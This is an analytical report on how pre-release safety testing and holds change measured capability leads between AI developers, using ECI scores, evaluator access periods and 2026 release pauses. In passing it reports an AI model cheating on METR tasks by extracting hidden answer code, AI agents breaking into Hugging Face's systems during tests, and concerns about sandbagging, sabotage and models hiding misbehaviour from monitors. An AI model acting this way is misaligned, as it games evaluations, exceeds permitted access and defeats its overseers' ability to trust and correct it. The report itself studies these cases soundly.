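# How Safety Testing Before Release Affects Measured Leads Between AI Developers

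## What a release hold is and how AI leads are counted in months

People usually state one AI developer's lead over another as the number of months between their public releases of equally capable models. But companies usually test a working model before releasing it, and some test for longer than others. If the leader holds its models back for longer than its competitor does, the count understates its lead.

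A model's *hold* is the time between its first use inside the company and its first general public release. A *measured lead* is the gap between two developers, counted from release dates. A *capability lead* is how much earlier one developer's models reached a given level of ability inside the company than the other's did. When both developers hold their models equally long, the two leads are equal. Testing meaningfully affects measured leads only if it delays some developers' releases more than others', and the difference is large compared with leads that are often only a few months.

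### From training run to public release

Most of the models in question are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers start with pretraining, a long computing run in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The pretrained model contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. To turn it into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it on worked examples, rewards it for solving coding and math problems, and trains it to refuse some requests. During this stage, employees begin using the model in their own work. The company may then offer it to selected customers or partners, which is a restricted release. In a general release, anyone can sign up to use the model or, if it is an open-weight model, download its parameters. Downloaded parameters can't be recalled, so a developer with doubts about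 safety has more reason to hesitate over an open-weight release than over a service it can switch off.

Several moments in this sequence could count as the day the model was "finished". For example, Z.ai, a Beijing company, built GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.2 had been public since 16 June 2026, so pretraining had ended before then. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Z.ai withheld the weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. By 16 October, *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for such tasks.

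Other models also have more than one possible date. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July.

First use by staff is the most practical place to start the clock, because a company can date it and because that is when having the model begins to make a difference. The end of pretraining is too early, since GLM-5.3 made its gains afterwards. The end of further training is hard to identify because developers keep adjusting a model in response to test results, and the timing of announcements depends on publicity. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, explains that a company's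 engineers can speed up their own research with a tool that competitors lack. The evaluation group METR warns in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that thieves can steal a model that is only in internal use, employees can misuse it, and it can act on goals that nobody intended. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use as well as before release.

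This starting point has drawbacks. The version staff first try may be rougher than the one customers get, and the hold would then overstate how long the released ability had existed. The company may also choose not to disclose the date. Finally, a hold can be longer than the safety testing it includes. A three-month hold might include only three weeks of testing. AI Frontiers reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use, but it attributes this to refinement and commercial advantage as well as safety testing, and does not say how much time each takes.

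A hold continues after a restricted release. A few security firms may have the model by then, but leads are usually measured from the general release, which is still to come.

### Putting models on one scale

Counting a lead also requires a way to tell whether two models are equally able, and a single benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a score) is rarely enough. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's scored 100%. On rewriting software tools in a different programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. The mathematics test was too easy to separate the two models, so its scores alone would have made them look nearly equal.

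The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview, into one score per model. It borrows from item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who have sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the paper behind it. Each model has an unknown ability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

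σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half, and the slope sets how quickly scores climb as ability grows. The statistical procedure estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Benchmarks that share some models work like links in a chain, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can sit on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

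The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Scores change slightly when new data come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in a table Epoch compiled around the end of 2025 and 146.5 in one from May 2026, though the model had not changed.

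A more serious weakness is that developers can train towards well-known tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others, which would inflate their scores and shrink the measured gap for a reason unrelated to holds. CAISI uses a simpler, related method that omits the slopes and is fitted to individual test questions.

### From scores to months

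The *backward-looking gap* uses model scores to measure how far the follower is behind the leader in time. It is the time since the last day on which the leader's best released model scored no higher than the follower's best model does today.

For example, in the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, at 150.0, and the first model to exceed Kimi's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind the frontier on its release day. Without a better open-weight model to replace it, the gap would have grown by one day every day, to more than six months by 28 May. Such a gap rises steadily over time and drops whenever the follower releases a good enough model.

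Scores have some error, so analysts also have to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. For its study of open-weight models between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled data. It counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average gap was four months under that rule and six months under a stricter one, which required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

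The *forward-looking gap* is a forecast of how long the follower will need to match the leader's best current model. In those same five months, open-weight models averaged 8 ECI points below the frontier, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a follower would need 8/14 of a year, or nearly seven months, to reach the leader's current level, though one that improved faster would need less time. Some of the difference between this estimate and the four-month figure comes from the lenient 5% rule.

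The two gaps also react differently to a jump by the leader. If the leader releases a model that scores 10 points higher, the backward-looking gap stays the same, because the follower's best model still matches the same older model. The forward-looking gap immediately grows by more than eight months, assuming progress of 14 points a year. This difference matters in 2026 because scores have risen faster. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which is about twice the earlier pace even if recalculation accounts for a point or two.

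### The published estimates

The main estimates come from Epoch and CAISI, and nearly all of them are backward-looking. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and, two months later, GLM-5.2, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Two other estimates cover only cyber abilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks. One is from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The other, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the ECI built for cyber abilities. The newest count, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is in days.

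| Source | Date | Follower | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
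| Barry | 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |

The comparisons between China and the United States overlap heavily with those between open and closed models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. So the spread in the table has other causes. One is the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own reported results put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests, some of which used problems that had never been public, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Test selection alone therefore made a difference of about six months to the measured lead. CAISI is an American agency, but it committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, which makes it less likely that it chose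 tests to favour American models.

A gap averaged over time also differs from one measured at a single model's release. Epoch's seven-month figure for China is an average over every day since 2023, including the long waits between Chinese releases. The gap peaked at 14 months just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 compare its release date with those of two American models, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so they measure the gap when a new Chinese release has just narrowed it.

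There is also no clear trend. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and rose to four in early 2026. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber abilities shrank, from 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2.

All these figures are based on release dates. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares the most capable *publicly released* models of each country. Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month estimate may be too low, in part because leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

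The o3 dates show roughly how much a hold can change the measured lead. When Epoch's data on Chinese models stopped in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3. The gap by then was eight months counted from o3's release in April, or twelve counted from the publication date in December 2024, if the model OpenAI had then was already as capable as the one it later released. Chinese developers also had unreleased models, and the lead changes only by the difference between the two sides' holds.

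## How unequal holds change a measured lead

Adding up a few dates shows why only the difference in holds matters. Suppose that developer A's staff first use a model of a certain ability at time t, and developer B's staff get an equally capable model L months later. A's capability lead is then L. If A holds its model for hA months, it releases at t + hA. If B holds its model for hB months, it releases at t + L + hB. The measured lead is the time between the two releases:

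(t + L + hB) − (t + hA) = L + hB − hA.

If both developers hold their models for six months, the public gets every model six months late but still sees the correct gap. If developer A holds its models longer than developer B, A's measured lead over B is too small by hA − hB, the difference between their holding times.

If a leader is seven months ahead and holds its models for three months before release, while its rival holds for one, the measured lead is 7 + 1 − 3 = 5 months. If the leader is only one month ahead and the holds are the same, the measured lead is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 month. The rival releases first, so the leader appears to be a month behind.

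Unequal holds reverse the measured order of two developers only when the capability lead is smaller than the difference in holds. That could easily happen between developers that are weeks apart, but it is much less likely between American and Chinese developers, whose measured gaps are mostly four to eight months. In their case, unequal holds would usually shrink the measured lead, though by an uncertain amount. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month to the gap, but gives no measurements.

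If a developer never releases the model it held and instead releases a later one that is just as good, hA in the formula has to run until the later release, because that is when the public first gets the ability. When the comparison is between countries, another company in the same country may have privately had an equally good model before the company that released first. The hold of the released model is then only a minimum for that country's side of the correction.

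### Which model's hold counts

The backward-looking gap depends on how long an older model, close to the follower's level, was held before release. For Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, that model was Gemini 3 Pro. If Google's staff had used Gemini 3 Pro for two months before its release and Moonshot AI's staff had used Kimi K2.6 for one, the five-month gap would become six months. Models that American companies were still holding in April 2026 would not affect this gap.

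Kimi K3 is a similar case. In July 2026, scaling01 placed it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. By then Anthropic had given selected partners a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimated at 161 ECI points, against 155.5 for Kimi K3. The backward-looking gap was the same whether or not Mythos Preview counted as released, because Kimi K3 was well below its level.

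A hold on the leader's newest model instead leaves the top model out of the public ranking. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article about an outside assessment of Anthropic, reports that Anthropic finished training a model labelled "Model 4" in September or October 2026 and had not released it by early November. Model 4 scored 178.6 on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, while the public Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. A ranking of public models therefore understated Anthropic's ability by about four points. Safety testing may not be the reason for the delay, since a company would rarely release a model within weeks of training it anyway.

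Missing models at the top matter most for the forward-looking gap, which starts from the leader's best model. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, eleven months after its restricted release on 7 April 2026. But Anthropic's employees had a version of the model from 24 February, and counting from that date makes the gap more than twelve months. scaling01 used the April date partly because the internal dates of the other models are unknown, so only Mythos Preview's date could have been corrected.

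Held models can also distort estimates of the pace of progress, which forecasters use to convert a difference in scores into months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but a forecaster without data on the leader's newest models may start from too low a score and also assume too slow a pace.

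These two effects occur at different times. While the leader holds a new model, the public ranking lacks its top entry, but the backward-looking gap is unaffected. The ranking is complete again once the leader releases the model. The backward-looking gap becomes too small later, when a follower matches that model and analysts count from the leader's delayed release date. A long hold in late 2026 might therefore not affect backward-looking gaps until 2027.

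### From months to ability

How much ability a hold hides depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI put the pace at about 15 ECI points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. At 15 points a year, two extra months hide

15 × 2/12 = 2.5 points.

Epoch's newer estimate of 14 points a year gives 2.3 points instead. That is roughly the difference between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released a month apart in early 2026.

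A difference of this size is hard to see in any one comparison. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, so the uncertainty in a single score is slightly larger than the effect of a two-month hold. The rules for matching models also matter. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models treated scores within one point as equal, and one point is about 24 days of progress at 15 points a year. Errors in individual scores partly average out over many comparisons, but a consistent difference in holds does not, because it always shifts the result in the same direction.

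METR's time horizon offers a more concrete scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Over two months, they grow by a factor of

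2^(2/3.6) ≈ 1.5.

The best public models reached about 27 hours in that study. A model two months further along the same trend would reach about 40 hours.

The two-month factor is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and a 10% change either way would leave the factor between 1.4 and 1.5. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the doubling time is biased because METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

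However, multiplying the time horizon by 1.5 does not always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to what METR assumes, so the conversion should work better for current models than it did for those with horizons of a few minutes.

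### If progress is not steady

The formula for months works even when progress is uneven, because it only compares dates for one level of ability. Converting those months into points requires steady progress, as does using one model's hold to correct the lead at another level.

Progress has been very uneven over short periods. In Epoch AI's data, the top score rose by only 0.3 points in the two months between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in 2025, then by 2.8 points in the six weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. A two-month hold can therefore hide almost nothing or much more than 2.5 points, depending on whether it covers a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, argues that this model made more than eight months of progress in two. The analysis also suggests that the model's unusually large size may explain the jump, in which case progress could slow again afterwards.

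The longer trend may also be changing. Epoch's straight line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives a top score of about 168 for November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, near the upper end of the 90% prediction interval. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary of it, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. At 1.4 to 1.9 times the pace of 15 points a year, a two-month delay would hide 3.5 to nearly 5 points.

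The result can depend on the measure. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of ability, but not in the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Developers also improve at different speeds, so holds of the same length can hide different amounts of ability. scaling01 fitted a trend to each company's record up to July 2026. Multiplying each company's rate of improvement by two months gives the ability that a two-month hold would hide there.

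| Developer | ECI points a year | Hidden by a two-month hold |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 13.8 | 2.3 points |
| OpenAI | 14.3 | 2.4 points |
| Z.ai | 16.2 | 2.7 points |
| Anthropic, without Mythos Preview | 18.1 | 3.0 points |
| Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | 25 | 4.2 points |

These trends rest on few models, as the effect of adding Mythos Preview shows. But they imply that equal holds cancel out only when the lead is measured in months. If Anthropic and Moonshot AI both held their models for two months, the measured lead in months would be correct, but the difference between their public scores would be up to two points too small.

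### Delayed release and delayed training

A delay in release hides ability that a developer already has. A delay in training means that the developer gets the ability later, which reduces its capability lead. In the example with a seven-month lead, two months of either kind of delay give the same public result:

| | Capability lead (L) | Leader's hold (hA) | Rival's hold (hB) | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
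| Original example | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Leader releases two months later | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Leader trains two months later | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

An analyst cannot distinguish the last two cases from release dates alone, and also needs to know when staff began using the model. The same is true of Anthropic's delays of autumn 2026. If a company pauses a training run because of a worrying test result, it really loses that time, so the analyst should not add it back to the company's lead.

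A developer can keep using a model internally while holding back its public release. In its study of Anthropic, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the company's speed-up, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers this figure substantially uncertain. The company keeps most of that benefit if employees can use a held model freely, but if safety concerns also restrict internal use, the hold slows research and becomes more like a delay in training.

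Even a delay that affects only release can reduce a company's real lead, because the company loses sales. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that more revenue helps a company pay for the computing power to build its next model. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. If a two-month delay pushed all of a company's revenue growth back by two months, its revenue on any given date would be about a third lower at Anthropic's growth rate and about a fifth lower at OpenAI's. The actual loss should be smaller, since customers can keep paying for older models and companies can also spend investors' money.

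Holding a release also delays the company's feedback from users. Customers try things that employees did not think of, and their complaints can guide further training. The loss from this delay is harder to estimate, and a restricted release may recover part of it.

Suppose these effects together delay the leader's next model by half a month. Two extra months of holding then reduce the capability lead from 7 months to 6.5 and the measured lead from 5 months to 2.5. Only half a month of that 2.5-month drop reflects a smaller capability lead.

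A hold can also protect a lead, because rivals cannot learn from a model they cannot use. One way they learn is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs or using the stronger model to judge a weaker one's work. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation attempts to Chinese developers, though nobody outside those companies knows how much those attempts helped. Keeping research methods secret can also protect a lead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it did so to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

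In the extreme case, the follower cannot catch up at all until the leader releases its model, and then needs k more months. The follower reaches that level at t + hA + k, so the capability lead is L = hA + k. Putting this into the formula gives

measured lead = (hA + k) + hB − hA = k + hB.

If a follower can start catching up only when the leader releases, the length of the leader's hold doesn't affect the measured lead. For example, if the follower needs four months after that release to match the leader's capability (k) and then holds its own model for one month, the measured lead is five months whether the leader holds for three months or releases at once. The capability lead is seven months with the leader's hold and four without it. The measured lead can therefore be two months smaller than the capability lead even though an earlier release would not have increased it. In practice, followers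 do much of their own research, so a longer hold by the leader probably shrinks the measured lead by between zero and the full length of the extra hold.

### When the follower holds its models longer

If the follower is more cautious and holds its models longer than the leader does, the measured lead is larger than the capability lead. For example, if the leader is seven months ahead in capability and holds its models for one month, while the follower holds its models for three, the measured lead is 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 months. With the same holds, a capability lead of one month would give a measured lead of three months.

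Chinese developers sometimes hold models too, and China's rules on checks before release could lengthen their holds. While Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, anyone comparing the cyber abilities of open and closed models had to use a weaker open-weight model. As long as no other open-weight model caught up, each day of that hold added a day to the measured gap.

Correcting a measured lead therefore requires knowing how long both developers held their models before release. In the first example, someone who knew only the leader's three-month hold would add it to the measured lead of five months and get eight, one month more than the true lead.

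## Testing by developers and outside evaluators, and when it delays a release

Developers can spend weeks testing a model without delaying its release by that long, because many tests run while the model is still in training or while other staff get the product ready. Testing delays the release only if it finishes after training and product preparation, or if it uncovers a problem that takes time to fix.

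### What developers test, and in what order

Developers report their tests in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how Anthropic saved several versions of the model during training, called snapshots, and ran automated tests on them. These tests measured how much the model could help someone make biological weapons, how well it could hack, and how well it could do AI research on its own. Some snapshots lacked the usual safety training, because refusals would have hidden what the model knew. To be cautious, Anthropic counted the highest score any snapshot reached.

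Tests that involve people take longer than automated ones. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model. Anthropic ran both on an earlier snapshot, so the tests could begin before the final model existed. It then used quick automated tests to check that the released model was about equally capable.

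Near the end, one team wrote a report on the model's dangerous abilities and another team criticised the report. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then decided how strong the safeguards had to be. The company also checked for misbehaviour such as deception, and gave UK AISI a snapshot of the model to test for signs that it would sabotage safety research. The released model differed slightly from that snapshot. For example, it refused fewer harmless requests and more often mentioned that it might be in a test.

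Some of the work can wait until after release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It published the report on 10 February 2026, five days after releasing the model.

Testing may take longer as models improve, because quick tests become less conclusive. Anthropic uses many of these tests to show that a model falls below a danger threshold. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the thresholds for automated AI research, so Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could replace a junior researcher. Such a survey is quick but gives weaker evidence than a clear test result, and a company that wanted stronger evidence would need more time.

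### When testing decides the release date

Suppose that testing takes T weeks and the rest of the launch work takes W weeks. That other work includes setting up servers, making the model cheaper to run and building the product around it. If both start on the same day, testing delays the release by

max(0, T − W) weeks.

Four weeks of tests beside six weeks of product work add nothing to the hold. Eight weeks of tests add two.

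Short tests can still cause a delay if they start late. If outside evaluators need a nearly final model that isn't ready until four weeks into the launch work, four weeks of testing will end in week eight, and the release will again be two weeks late. Running slow tests on an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic did, avoids some of this delay.

Fixing a problem found in testing takes additional time. Suppose the four weeks of tests start on the first day and find that the model's safeguards are easy to get around. If the company needs five weeks to improve them and one to test them again, the model is ready after ten weeks, four weeks after the product work is finished. If the model had passed, the tests would have caused no delay. Faster testing would have revealed the problem sooner, but the company would still have needed five weeks to fix it.

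Average testing times can also be misleading. If tests take four weeks for three models and eight weeks for a fourth, the average is five weeks, which is less than the six weeks of product work. But the fourth model still comes out two weeks late, and the others can't come out early to offset this, so the average delay is half a week.

All of this assumes that the company waits for its tests. A company can instead choose a launch date and do whatever testing fits before it. Testing then doesn't lengthen the hold, and a tighter schedule makes the tests less thorough.

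### How long outside evaluators get

The best public evidence on the timing of safety testing is about outside evaluators. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what system cards and evaluators' reports have disclosed. Its compiler used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The evaluators include METR, the British and American government institutes, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and SecureBio (which works on biological threats).

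| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | First snapshot 10 July, preliminary results 1 August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September |
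| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | First snapshot 24 January |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April |

Most of these periods are about a week, well short of the 20 working days that an EU guideline gives as appropriate for most tests. GPT-5 had the longest of the recent models, at 28 days from METR's first snapshot to release. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's head, Beth Barnes, as saying that OpenAI gave evaluators much more access than usual. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR used that access to search the model's written reasoning, with the help of AI, for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a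 checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

METR has also evaluated newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR (2026) lists the kinds of access METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol, such as access to the final model and its raw reasoning, but its summary gives no dates.

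That evaluation also shows that testing is limited by more than time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Much of that gap would probably have remained after a longer test. METR also warns that future models may learn to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring. METR believes ordinary pre-release tests cannot check for this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

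### What an access period leaves out

An evaluator's access period differs from the total time spent on testing. The developer starts its own tests much earlier, during training. Several evaluators often work at once, as UK AISI and CAISI probably did on Opus 4.5, so adding their access periods would count the same days twice. Evaluators also don't always work throughout their access period. METR had its first snapshot of GPT-5 four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that evaluators often share one connection to the model with a cap on usage, which limits how much they can do in that time. Companies also disclose access periods for only some models, so the periods in the table may not be typical.

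The time between an evaluator's first access and the release is also only a rough upper limit on the delay its work causes. That time was 28 days for METR and GPT-5, 11 days for UK AISI and Opus 4.5, and 12 days for Apollo and Opus 4.6. If OpenAI had been waiting for METR throughout those 28 days, the wait would have hidden about 1.1 ECI points at a pace of 14 points a year. The true delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI is unlikely to have finished all its other launch work by 10 July, when METR first got access.

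In some cases, developers did not wait for outside evaluators before releasing a model. OpenAI's outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but the company released the model on 13 May. Apollo received a second snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 26 January 2026 but decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic released the model ten days later. Its system card has a section on the integrity of its evaluations "under time pressure". In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who praised Anthropic for disclosing the short testing time but said that outside testers had no time for meaningful tests.

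Evaluators have little power to insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Some evaluators said they now get days for testing, when they used to get weeks. The evidence therefore suggests that outside testing rarely delays a release by more than a week or two, and often doesn't delay it at all.

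That could change if evaluators started earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is a less important barrier. Testing during training would leave less to do before the launch and could shorten the delay. But pausing training for the tests would reduce the developer's capability lead.

### Earlier and longer holds

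Some holds have lasted much longer than these access periods. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. The company used that time both to test the model and to improve it and its safeguards.

Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was unsure whether such a new technology was safe and didn't want to start a race between developers. Only the first is a reason for testing. Even if the model had passed every test, Anthropic might still have held it back to avoid starting a race.

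Developers would find it harder now to delay a release for seven months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a company that waited that long would have two or three better models ready before it released the first.

More recently, OpenAI waited 117 days between announcing o3 and releasing it. By OpenAI's count, METR's work took 15 of those days. OpenAI also ran its own tests, but filling the other 102 days would have taken a great deal more testing. It may also have spent part of the gap training the model further.

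In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, then its newest model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* links the decision to earlier tests, including one in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source told Axios that this incident had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about developing larger models safely. The delay therefore seems to have come more from what the tests revealed, and the work needed to respond, than from the time the tests took.

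Axios suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of concerns about hacking. That depends on whether a delayed release counts, because Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos-class models from the general public until June to put stronger cyber safeguards in place.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the Astra pause added to the hold. OpenAI continued other parts of the work, and it's unclear how much of the pause applied to training and how much to a model staff were already using. A commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn, but gave no evidence.

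### Anthropic's delays of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for laws to slow the development of advanced AI and described several steps that Anthropic had already taken. These steps affect a measured lead in different ways, and some news reports confused two of them.

The first is a delay to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph about it. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

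Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause is to last until the classifiers improve, and Amodei did not say how long it would be. The company also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

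Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on the release pause but reported it as six weeks long, which was the length of the pretraining delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly described the six weeks as a delay to training. Johnson's error matters because, of the two delays, only the release pause lengthens a hold.

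*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports two further measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

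| Measure | What it postpones | Add it to the hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The start of training | No |
| Pause on general releases | Public access to finished models | Yes, once its length is known |
| Limits on internal use of one model | Full use by staff | Only if they also delay the release |
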